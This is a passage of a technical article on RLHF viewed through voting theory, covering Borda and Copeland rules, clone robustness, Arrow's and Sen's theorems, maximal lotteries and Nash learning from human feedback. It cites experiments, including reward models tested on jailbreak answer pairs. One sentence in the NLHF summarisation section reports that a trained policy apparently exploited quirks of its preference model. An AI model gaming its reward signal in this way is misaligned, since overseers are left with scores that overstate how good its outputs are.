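They then fine-tuned reward models from the language model Llama-2-7B and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. The jailbreak rate below is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful answer higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the reward model agreed with human annotators about which answer was more helpful, on a different set of prompts.

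| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, scored cautiously | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

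DPL detected the mixture. For the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 on the two sets combined. The categorical version showed the same pattern, with r² values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 respectively.

Detecting the conflict made the scores safer only when DPL scored each answer by its 1st percentile, the value it has an estimated 1 per cent chance of falling below. With average scores, both versions of DPL ranked harmful answers higher more often than the standard model did. Harmful answers to jailbreak prompts tend to be helpful by one standard and terrible by the other, so their scores are widely spread and their 1st percentile is low. In the best case, using the 1st percentile cut the number of harmful choices from about 47 of the 187 pairs to about 25, and helpfulness accuracy fell by two percentage points.

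These numbers describe reward models. The experiment didn't train a chatbot on the new scores, so it doesn't show that users would have received fewer harmful answers. It is also nearly three years old and used a model that is small by today's standards. The conflict was between two sets of instructions, one of which should win when someone asks for dangerous help. When people disagree about advice or politics, there is no side that should win in the same way. Scoring by the 1st percentile would then penalise any answer that divides people, and could strengthen RLHF's tendency to favour bland answers.

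DPL also can't recover how strongly people feel, because the comparisons don't include that information. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, for this reason, no method can always rank answers by average utility from comparisons alone. Procaccia and colleagues later showed that the error in estimating average rewards can be arbitrarily large. DPL also simplifies by treating the scores of the two answers in a pair as independent draws. In the running example they aren't, because the people who dislike A are the ones who like B best.

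### The result depends on which answers developers sample

In RLHF, the rivals that determine an answer's Borda score are whatever answers developers happened to sample. In the running example, let *a*, *b* and *c* be the shares of A, B and C among the sampled answers, so that they add up to 1. Counting a comparison of an answer with itself as a tie, the Borda scores of A and B are

$$\text{Borda}(A) = 0.5a + 0.55b + 0.55c, \qquad \text{Borda}(B) = 0.45a + 0.5b + c$$

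and the difference is

$$\text{Borda}(B) - \text{Borda}(A) = 0.45c - 0.05(a+b) = 0.5c - 0.05$$

So B ranks above A only when C, the refusal, makes up more than a tenth of the sample. C can't win, since everyone prefers B to it, but its share determines whether A or B does. With the same annotator preferences, B leads by 0.12 when C makes up a third of the sample, and A leads by 0.025 when C makes up a twentieth.

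Developers usually sample answers from the reference model, so *c* is roughly how often that model refuses to advise. With a cautious reference model, RLHF would reward gentle advice most, and with a bolder one it would reward blunt advice most. This is arguably reasonable, because training aims to improve on what the model would otherwise write, and an answer it never produces arguably shouldn't count. But the result can also depend on how many wordings of the same answer the sample contains. Suppose the sample has 20 differently worded answers, of which ten give blunt advice, nine give gentle advice and one is a refusal. Blunt advice is ahead. Adding two rewordings of the refusal raises the share of refusals to 3 in 22, which puts gentle advice ahead.

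Halpern and colleagues explain that language models produce so many clones like these because a model's probability tends to concentrate on a few kinds of answer, each of which comes in many paraphrases, orderings and lengths. The number of versions in the data depends as much on sampling and filtering as on anybody's preferences. Developers can find and merge exact copies, but near-copies are harder because there is no obvious point at which two answers stop being the same.

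### Making the reward robust to near-duplicates

Procaccia and colleagues turned this concern into a formal requirement. They represent each answer as a point in space, for instance by an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text so that similar texts lie close together. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a new answer *y′* within ε of an existing answer *y* has only these small effects:

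$$|r_{\text{new}}(y) - r_{\text{new}}(y')| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad |r_{\text{new}}(z) - r_{\text{old}}(z)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every existing answer } z$$

When a near-copy of an answer is added, the two must get almost the same reward, and every existing answer must keep almost the reward it had. This requirement applies only when the data match the population's true win rates, since otherwise the near-copy could add useful evidence. It is stricter than the classical axiom in one respect, because it limits changes in every reward, not just changes in which answer wins.

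Ordinary RLHF fails the test even for an exact copy. The proof uses three groups of annotators whose majority preferences form a cycle in which *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*. At first *a* has the highest total of win rates, 1.59 against 1.50 for *b*. Adding a copy of *c* gives *a* another narrow loss and *b* another comfortable win, so *b* moves ahead by 2.14 to 2.04.

Their remedy keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but gives less weight to answers in crowded areas. Developers first choose a reference space *S* that stands for all possible answers. The weight w(y) is the fraction of *S* that lies closer to *y* than to any other sampled answer. The loss becomes

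$$\mathcal{L}_w(r) = -\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

In the paper's example, answers at three corners of a unit square, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The near-copy gets 0.395 of the remaining 0.42, and the original gets the rest. As the near-copy moves closer to the original, the first two weights return to their old values. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is robust to approximate clones, provided that each annotator's rewards change only gradually across the space.

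They also ran a small simulation with one prompt, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and then played three types of annotator:

| Share of annotators | Favourite topic | Next | Least favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

One dataset of 1,000 comparisons used those three topics. Another added restaurants, a near-copy of food. If the annotators always followed their tastes and treated restaurants exactly as food, the extra topic would lower the average win rate for romance from 0.53 to 0.50 and raise the rate for art from 0.50 to 0.55. The researchers trained small neural networks as reward models on these datasets. Under the ordinary loss, the topic with the highest average reward switched from romance to art, as those win rates would suggest. Under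 the weighted loss, the rewards for all three original topics changed little.

This supports the theorem in a case built to show the problem. The researchers simulated the annotators and trained no language model on either set of rewards. They say the example doesn't show how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice, and that ordinary answers to such a prompt might be more evenly mixed. The theorem also assumes plenty of comparisons for every pair of answers, whereas in practice each generated answer may appear in only one. The researchers suggest grouping similar answers and treating each group as a single candidate, which would again require deciding what counts as similar.

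The weighted loss is still a form of Borda's rule. It ranks answers by their average win rate against rivals, but weights each rival by its share of the space instead of its share of the sample. In the running example, the only change to the calculation is that *c* is now the fraction of the space closest to a refusal. B still beats A only if that fraction exceeds a tenth. Extra rewordings of the refusal can no longer change that fraction much, but the choice of embedding, distance measure and reference space can.

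Procaccia and colleagues tried two reference spaces in the Paris simulation. One was a high-dimensional cube, which they concede may contain many points that don't correspond to any sensible answer. The other stayed closer to the observed answers. The rewards were stable under both, which is reassuring about duplicates but doesn't show which space gives each kind of answer its proper weight. Assuming that annotators feel similarly about nearby answers is also risky. Two pieces of medical advice that differ only by the word "not" may have similar embeddings, even though annotators wouldn't consider them duplicates.

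## Which requirements of voting theory does RLHF break, and does it matter?

Every voting rule that uses only rankings, including Borda's rule, breaks some reasonable requirement. How much this matters for RLHF depends on how often people's judgements of a model's answers fall into the patterns that cause these failures. Most published work proves that the failures can occur, and much less measures how often they do.

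### The theorems of Arrow and Sen

Arrow proved in 1951 that when a finite group ranks three or more options, no rule can turn every possible combination of their rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three conditions. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, no one person may dictate the result, and the group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. The last condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

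Borda's rule breaks independence. In the running example, gentle advice (B) has a higher Borda score than blunt advice (A). If the 45 annotators who prefer B moved the refusal (C) from second place to last, A would overtake B, although nobody would have changed their mind about A and B.

Amartya Sen's 1970 theorem is about individual rights. Sen required only that at least two people each have the final say over one pair of options, such as two that differ only in what that person reads. He proved that no rule can meet this requirement, respect unanimity and avoid cycles for every combination of preferences. His example has two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have the other man read it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read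 it. If each man decides about his own reading, "nobody reads it" beats "the prude reads it", and "the other man reads it" beats "nobody reads it". But both men prefer "the prude reads it" to "the other man reads it", which completes a cycle.

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), Abhilash Mishra applied both theorems to RLHF by treating the people who give feedback as voters. He concluded from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting protocol exists for democratically aligning AI systems with everyone, and from Sen's that a model aligned with everyone's values will always violate some user's private ethical preferences. He recommended that rules require developers to disclose how they combine votes, and that developers align models with particular groups of users.

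### Do the theorems apply to a language model?

Mishra's "always" is too strong, because the theorems show only that every rule fails for some combination of preferences, and a given population may not have such preferences. Suppose the possible answers to a prompt can be ordered from gentle to blunt, and everyone likes an answer less the further it is from their favourite. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting then produces no cycles, provided the number of voters is odd. Sen's conflict also disappears if people care only about their own reading.

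Developers could also escape Arrow's theorem by collecting utilities that can be compared between people and ranking answers by average utility. Asking for ratings from 1 to 10 wouldn't be enough, because one person's 7 may mean something different from another's. Sen proved that Arrow's result still holds when a rule can use the size of each person's utility gaps but can't compare utilities between people.

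A language model can also randomise, which Arrow's framework doesn't allow. Suppose a developer picks an annotator at random for each conversation and follows that person's ranking. The chance that A ranks above B then equals the share of people who prefer A to B. That chance depends on nothing else, is 100 per cent when everyone agrees, and isn't decided by any single person. In the running example, the model would give blunt advice 55 per cent of the time and gentle advice 45 per cent. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, propose a similar target, group preference matching, and prove that ordinary RLHF can miss it. However, a model that follows this target never offers a compromise that is nobody's first choice, and it sometimes gives an answer that a few people love and everyone else finds appalling.

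Serving users separately avoids Arrow's problem more directly, because a model that gives blunt advice to some people and gentle advice to others doesn't need a group ranking. It doesn't avoid Sen's problem, because letting each user decide what the model tells them is the kind of right Sen described, and it conflicts with unanimity when people care about what the model tells others. They often have good reason to care, for instance if someone asks how to make a poison. Mishra proposes aligning models with particular groups, but each group would still have disagreements of its own.

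Arrow's theorem is therefore compatible with a sensible form of RLHF, but developers who rely on rankings must give up one of its conditions. Independence is a common choice. Unanimity is much harder to give up. Borda's rule satisfies it, but a practical reward model may not.

### How a reward model can overrule everyone

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied reward models that can't score each answer separately. They represent an answer *y* by a list of numbers φ(y), called its features, and compute its reward as a weighted sum:

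$$r_\theta(y) = \theta \cdot \phi(y) = \theta_1\phi_1(y) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(y)$$

Training adjusts only the weights θ, which all answers share. This corresponds to freezing a language model and training one new final layer. Ge and her co-authors named the study of voting under this restriction "linear social choice".

"Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback" proves that Bradley-Terry training can break two requirements of voting theory, and so can training with a wide range of other convex losses. The first, unanimity, requires the reward model to rank one answer above another if everyone does. The second, pairwise majority consistency, applies when some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers. If the reward model is able to produce that ranking, it must do so. Training can break both requirements even if developers know everyone's full ranking, and even if a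 weighted sum of the answers' features can reproduce each person's ranking exactly.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the unanimity failure with just one annotator and three answers. To illustrate their example with numbers, suppose the two features are length and accuracy, both measured relative to a short draft. The annotator cares ten times as much about accuracy as about length. The developer fits the Bradley-Terry model to the annotator's three comparisons but limits the size of the weights by requiring their squares to add up to 1.

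| Answer | Length | Accuracy | Annotator's utility | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Corrected | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.045 | −0.05 |
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best fit gives length a weight of 1.00 and accuracy a weight of 0.02. It ranks the short answer above the corrected one, although the only annotator prefers the corrected one. The long answer appears in two of the three comparisons and differs from the other answers by about one unit of length, so a large weight on length ranks both pairs correctly by wide margins. The other two answers are so alike that ranking them wrongly adds very little to the loss. The annotator's own weights, scaled to the same size, would order all three pairs correctly but by narrow margins, which gives a higher Bradley-Terry loss.

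Developers don't usually impose such a strict limit, but disagreement has a similar effect. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer longer answers and 30 per cent prefer shorter ones, a very large weight on length fits the 30 per cent badly, so the loss itself keeps the weight down. The proof by Ge and colleagues uses two groups with opposite rankings of three answers. In the Bradley-Terry case, the best fit to those disputed comparisons puts all its weight on one feature and none on the other. The proof then adds a near-copy of each answer. One copy is slightly worse on the weighted feature and slightly better on the ignored one, and both groups prefer it to the original, for different reasons. The reward model ranks it below the original. (The published proof contains an incorrect parameter value, which Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*,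 say is correctable.)

Penalising the reward model only when it disagrees with the majority on a pair restores majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues proved that every linear rule based only on which answer wins each majority contest can still break unanimity. They therefore designed a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (another name for unanimity). It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it goes through the remaining answers, starting with those that win the most head-to-head contests, and picks the first one that some set of weights could put there. Those weights must also preserve the places already filled and rank every unanimously preferred answer above its rival. A standard linear program can check whether such weights exist, and *m* answers require at most about *m*² checks.

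The rule satisfies both requirements. It also ranks an answer first if more than half of the annotators do, and it never demotes the top answer because an annotator has come to like it more. However, it requires every unanimous preference and every majority preference as input, and developers could only estimate these from ordinary data. It also assumes that each annotator's ranking fits the linear form. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that without this assumption there may be no weights that respect every unanimous preference, in which case the rule returns nothing. Ge and colleagues say their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods.

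### Do larger reward models or better data help?

Making the reward model more flexible does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the problem can persist in reward models that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and in neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and a suitable limit on the size of their parameters. Two features and three annotators are enough for it to occur, but their construction uses more carefully placed answers as the model becomes more flexible. For a polynomial of degree *d*, it uses d(d+1) + 2 answers, which is 4 for a linear model and 112 for degree 10.

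For any fixed model of these kinds, there are answers on which it fails. But if the answers are fixed first, a flexible enough model can score each one separately, and Bradley-Terry training then respects unanimity. Production reward models are very flexible, and as Halpern and colleagues note, developers often train the features along with the final layer. The theorems don't show how close such models come to scoring each answer separately.

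Unanimity is also rare in large groups of people, so breaking it looks less important there. Hollender and Kraiczy reply that the voters can be principles instead of people. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, developers write down principles and have answers judged against them. If the principles are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, all three will often favour the same answer. A reward model that broke unanimity could then prefer an answer that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than the one all three favour.

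They also examined whether different comparison data would help. In the example above, the compared answers differed mostly in length, so length dominated the fit. Suppose instead that the differences between compared answers all have the same size and point in every direction of the feature space equally often. Then, under some further assumptions, linear reward models respect unanimity even on pairs that nobody compared, though majority consistency can still fail. Real comparisons are far less uniform, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing which answers to compare.

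Nasipuri and colleagues are among the few to measure how often a fitted reward model breaks these requirements. Their method starts with a linear reward and adds a separate correction to each answer's score. A linear program finds the weights and corrections that satisfy every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow, while keeping the corrections small. New answers have no corrections, so a second version also penalises every pair the linear part gets wrong by itself.

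They tested this on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes group statements for people who disagree. In each case, five people had ranked four statements written by a language model. The researchers sampled 500 of these cases at a time, described each statement by 768 features, and used only the linear part of the reward.

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
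|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Linear program, second version | 0.44% | 1.72% |

So unanimity failures occur in real preference data, at least with a linear model, but they are uncommon. Majority failures were ten times as frequent. Some of those would occur even with separate scores for each answer, because Borda's rule doesn't always follow the majority.

The improvement is harder to interpret because the researchers counted errors on the same pairs they had used for fitting. Five hundred cases with six pairs each give at most 3,000 pairs, and a model with 768 weights can memorise many of them. The low error rates therefore don't show that the method would rank new statements better. The researchers also didn't train a language model with either reward.

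More flexible models can't remove majority cycles at all. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate this problem from the limits of the features. Let P be the true win rate for a pair of answers, and let P<sub>φ</sub> be the average win rate over all pairs that look the same to the reward model. The loss above the unavoidable minimum then splits in two:

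$$\text{excess loss} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_\phi)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_\phi \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]$$

where Δr is the difference between the two rewards. The first term is information that the features discard. The second is whatever the scores fail to fit in the information that remains.

Their example is a cycle in which each of three answers beats the next by two to one, and the third beats the first by the same margin. If the features can't distinguish the first answer from the third, the reward model must predict an even split between them instead of two to one. If the features distinguish all three, the reward model still can't fit the cycle, because differences in reward around a cycle always add up to zero and matching these win rates would require them to add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08.

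Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features reduce the first kind of loss but increase the second. In their experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot conversations, total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. This isn't a reason to give reward models fewer features, because a perfectly fitted model could ignore the extra ones. Adding features therefore can't raise the lowest achievable loss on the same data. In the three-answer example, the best reward model scores all the answers equally with either set of features, so the total loss is the same. The minimum at an intermediate number of features probably reflects how the researchers fitted or restricted the rewards. Their more secure point is that no single score can represent a cycle, however good the features are.

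### When one person labels each pair

Xiao and colleagues asked why RLHF works well in practice if it breaks so many requirements. They argue that the usual way of collecting data prevents the majority failures. Developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair of answers, because paying a second doubles the cost. If exactly one person judges every pair of answers to a prompt, each recorded win rate is either 0 or 1. They proved that in that case a reward model with a separate score for each answer satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks the Condorcet winner first whenever the data contain one.

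By the Borda result, the reward model ranks answers by their average recorded win rates. When every recorded win rate is 0 or 1, an answer's average is the share of rivals it beats. Copeland's rule ranks answers by that same share, so the two rules agree on such data.

The theorem is correct, but each majority in it is a single annotator's judgment. In the running example, suppose a different random annotator judges each of the three pairs. B always beats C, while A beats B 55 per cent of the time and beats C 55 per cent of the time. A is the true Condorcet winner in the population, but the labels show A as the winner in only 30 per cent of cases. They show B as the winner in 45 per cent and form a cycle in the remaining 25 per cent. If one annotator ranks all three answers, the reward model just copies that person's ranking.

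The result also does not carry over to a reward model that learns from many prompts, because shared parameters bring back the averaging that single labels seemed to remove. Suppose there are thousands of prompts like this one, with a single label for each pair, and the reward model treats the prompts alike. Across the prompts, 55 per cent of labels favour blunt over gentle advice, 55 per cent favour blunt advice over a refusal, and all favour gentle advice over a refusal. Bradley-Terry training on those figures ranks gentle advice first, as before.

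There is also little evidence that real data meet the condition. Xiao and colleagues argue that they do from labelling practice and cost, but don't measure a dataset. They cite OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early RLHF model for which labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. They don't test whether models trained on such data work well because of the condition, and they describe RLHF's good behaviour under it as "largely incidental".

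Where developers do collect several labels for each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing them with the majority's verdict before training:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} \mathbf{1}\big[P(y \succ z) > \tfrac{1}{2}\big]\,\log\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

The bracketed term is 1 if most annotators prefer *y* to *z* and 0 otherwise. Every pair again has a clear winner, now chosen by an actual majority, so the reward model follows Copeland's rule. In the running example, the ranking becomes A, B, C. Given separate scores and everyone's complete ranking, this method satisfies unanimity and majority consistency, and ranks any Condorcet winner first.

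According to Halpern and colleagues, the developers of many prominent deployments already do this, reducing conflicting labels to a majority vote because they regard the rest as noise. A step that looks like data cleaning can therefore change the voting rule from Borda's to Copeland's, and in the running example it changes which answer comes first.

Majority labels do not record the size of each majority. The 55 to 45 split between A and B is labelled the same way as the unanimous preference for B over C, so the reward model scores A as far above B as B above C. The policy then shifts strongly towards an answer that 45 per cent of people like least. Close majorities are also hard to identify. With three labels per pair, most labels would favour A over B only 57 per cent of the time, and with 101 labels about 84 per cent of the time.

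### How often could the choice of rule matter?

When a prompt has only two answers and every annotator has an equal vote, Borda's rule and Copeland's rule both pick the majority's choice. Many public datasets have this form. On such data, the choice of rule can matter only through how the reward model generalises from one prompt to another.

With more answers, it depends on how much people disagree. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported that InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. If every pair of answers were equally contested, the labellers would split about 84 to 16 on each. Anthropic's researchers and its annotators agreed about 63 per cent of the time, which would imply a split of roughly three to one. In practice, these averages combine many easy comparisons with some that divide people almost evenly.

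A short calculation shows which splits are close enough to matter. Suppose a share *p* of annotators prefer A to B, and developers sample *m* answers equally often. Under Borda's rule, each person who prefers A gives it at least one point more than B, and each person who prefers B gives it at most m − 1 points more than A. B can therefore overtake A only if

$$(1-p)(m-1) > p, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{m-1}{m}$$

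With three answers, Borda's rule can overturn only a majority smaller than two-thirds. With nine answers, it could in principle overturn a majority of up to eight-ninths, but only if nearly everyone in the minority ranked B near the top and A near the bottom. At an average split of 84 to 16, the rules could not conflict with three answers but could with seven or more.

The contested pairs are also where combining preferences least resembles correcting errors. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined datasets with several labels per pair and sorted the causes of disagreement into unclear tasks, response style, refusals and annotation errors. They concluded that most disagreements didn't fit the usual assumption that they are noise.

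A three-way cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, also requires at least one close majority, of two-thirds or less. Anyone with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps, so the three majorities average no more than two-thirds.

Theoretical estimates of how often cycles occur depend on the assumed distribution of preferences. Xiao and colleagues cite a result by Liu and colleagues that, even with three labellers, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. The 21.5 per cent chance quoted earlier assumed that every ranking was equally likely, and cycles seem to be rarer in real elections. They could be more or less common among chatbot answers than among election candidates, and direct counts are scarce because they require several people to rank at least three answers to the same prompt. The results from Dong and colleagues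 don't provide such a count, because a single score can fit win rates badly even when there is no majority cycle, as it does in the running example.

The position of a cycle also matters, because only a cycle among the leading answers leaves a developer without a majority favourite to train towards. A long list of answers may contain a cycle among poor ones that the trained model would hardly ever produce, and still have a clear Condorcet winner.

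## What changes when RLHF is given a different voting rule?

Researchers have adapted three majority-based rules for RLHF, namely maximal lotteries, Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule. Maximal lotteries have received the most attention, partly because they give a usable result even when majorities form a cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, also supports them with Brandl and Brandt's 2020 proof that, under some assumptions about how people compare lotteries, only maximal lotteries satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions while treating all voters equally.

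### Maximal lotteries as a game

Suppose 100 annotators rank three answers to a prompt. Thirty rank them A, B, C, forty rank them B, C, A, and thirty rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 70 to 30.

Imagine a game in which two players each pick an answer without seeing the other's choice. Each player's payoff is the majority margin of their answer over the other player's, as a share of the annotators. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum.

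| Own answer | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

As in rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks the same answer loses to anyone who guesses it. A player can avoid this by choosing at random. If they pick A, B and C with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, their expected payoffs against each possible reply are

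$$\text{against A: } -0.2b + 0.4c, \qquad \text{against B: } 0.2a - 0.4c, \qquad \text{against C: } -0.4a + 0.4b$$

All three are zero when *a* and *b* are equal and each is twice *c*. The maximal lottery is therefore 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. It is also the game's Nash equilibrium, so neither player can do better by switching while the other keeps using it.

In this cycle, Copeland's rule ties all three answers, since each wins one contest. Kemeny's rule ranks them B, C, A, which overrides only the narrowest majority. Borda's rule also puts B first, so ordinary RLHF with a small β would nearly always output B, although 60 of the 100 annotators prefer A to B.

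In the running example, where blunt advice (A) beats both gentle advice (B) and a refusal (C) by 55 to 45, there is no cycle. A lottery that gives B probability b and C probability c has an expected margin of −0.1(b + c) against A, which is negative unless A has all the probability. The maximal lottery therefore always gives blunt advice. It randomises when majorities conflict, but it doesn't divide probability in proportion to support. If six of the 55 people who prefer A switched to the other group's ranking, B would beat A by 51 to 49, and the lottery would go from always choosing A to always choosing B.

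When the options are all possible texts, one text is unlikely to beat every other. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest aiming instead for the Smith set, the smallest group of answers that each beat every answer outside it. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, this might be a group of good summaries that a majority prefers to all the rest, even if people disagree about which is best.

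### From lotteries to policies

NLHF plays the same game with whole policies instead of single answers. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a random annotator prefers an answer from policy π to an answer from policy π′. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train towards

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;\Big[P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

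Both players pay a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Munos and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, show that the equilibrium satisfies

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi^* \mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

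This is the exact solution for RLHF, except that NLHF replaces an answer's reward with its win rate against the policy's own answers. If the win rate were measured against a fixed sample of answers instead, it would be the answer's Borda score.

This difference reverses the result in the running example. If the reference policy gives the three answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the equilibrium gives A 55 per cent of the time, B 41 per cent and C 4 per cent. With β at 0.01, it gives A about 99 per cent of the time. Ordinary RLHF moves towards B as β shrinks. (The two methods need different values of β, because win rates only range from 0 to 1 and rewards have no such limits.)

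### How Nash-MD trains a policy

Developers first fit a preference model, a network that reads two answers together and predicts how likely a random person is to prefer one over the other. Since it doesn't give each answer a single score, it can represent a cycle. Unlike Borda scores, its predictions also don't depend on which answers developers sampled, given enough data and a flexible enough network.

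Munos and colleagues then use an algorithm called Nash-MD, after mirror descent, a standard optimisation method. It starts from the reference policy and repeats three steps, with a step size α:

1. Create an opponent by blending the current policy with the reference policy: π̃<sub>t</sub>(y) is proportional to π<sub>t</sub>(y)<sup>1−αβ</sup> π<sub>ref</sub>(y)<sup>αβ</sup>.
2. Calculate each answer's win rate against this opponent, P(y ≻ π̃<sub>t</sub>).
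3. Multiply the opponent's probability for each answer by exp(α × win rate), and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is the new policy.

Suppose the three answers in the cycle above start with equal probabilities. Their win rates are 0.47 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.50 for C, so B becomes more common, as it would under Borda's rule. But A beats B, so A's win rate rises, and as A becomes more common, C's rises too. A policy that only plays against itself can keep circling in this way. Blending in the reference policy damps this cycling, and Munos and colleagues proved that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium. Self-play preference optimisation (SPO), an alternative by Swamy and colleagues, guarantees convergence only for the average of all the policies that training passes through, and storing many copies of a language model takes a lot of memory.

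Nobody can calculate the win rate of every possible text, so the practical version of Nash-MD works with samples. For each prompt, the current policy writes an answer *y* and the blended opponent writes a rival *y′*. The preference model compares them, and training makes *y* more likely or less likely according to the sign and size of

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

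Developers can set the weight of the reference policy in the blend separately. A weight of 0 gives pure self-play, and a weight of 1 trains the policy only to beat the reference policy.

### The original summarisation study

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarizing posts from the TL;DR dataset. They fitted a reward model and a preference model to about 93,000 human comparisons, then trained versions of T5X-Large, a Google language model, with RLHF and with NLHF. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each match-up, so the win rates below have a margin of error of up to 2.3 percentage points.

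| Weight of the reference policy in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (reference policy only) | 14.8% |

The best version of NLHF clearly beat RLHF, but the results don't suggest that the voting rule was responsible. Self-play is the version that would settle exactly at the game's equilibrium, and it did no better than RLHF. The best version, with a fixed weight of 0.125, instead trains toward the best reply to a blend of the policy and the reference policy. The voting rule may still help, since self-play may not have reached its equilibrium, but the gain appeared only with a particular choice of opponent.

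The two methods also learned from different models. NLHF used a preference model that matched human choices in about 78 per cent of test comparisons, and RLHF used a reward model that matched them in about 76 per cent. Self-play beat RLHF 74 per cent of the time when judged by the preference model it was trained on, far more often than when PaLM 2 was the judge. This suggests that some of the apparent improvement came from exploiting quirks of the preference model. Munos and colleagues say they weren't trying to show that either method is superior, and that a fair comparison would have to account for the quality of the two learned models.

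### An experiment with known voters

Maura-Rivero and colleagues isolated the voting rule more directly by using simulated voters. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, to name its favourite colour. Two of the five voters ranked the colours red, green, blue, and the other three ranked them blue, red, green. A majority ranked blue first, but red has the highest Borda score. The researchers drew 2,048 comparisons from these voters and trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with SPO.

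SPO samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each one with its average win rate against the others. The SPO model answered blue almost every time, while the RLHF model answered red almost every time. When the researchers removed green from the options, the RLHF model switched to blue and the SPO model still answered blue. With three voters whose preferences formed a cycle, SPO produced each colour about a third of the time, whereas RLHF converged on green, which had no more support than the other two.

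These results show that the theory can predict a trained language model's output, at least when that output is one word. However, the experiment didn't train the two methods under equal conditions. SPO used vote shares taken directly from the dataset, while RLHF had to learn a reward model. SPO also trained for 30 passes through the data, against four for RLHF, and the researchers made a tenth of SPO's training samples uniformly random colours. These advantages may have helped SPO reach its target, but they don't explain why RLHF chose red, as Borda's rule predicts.

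### Does the gain come from the rule or from fresh samples?

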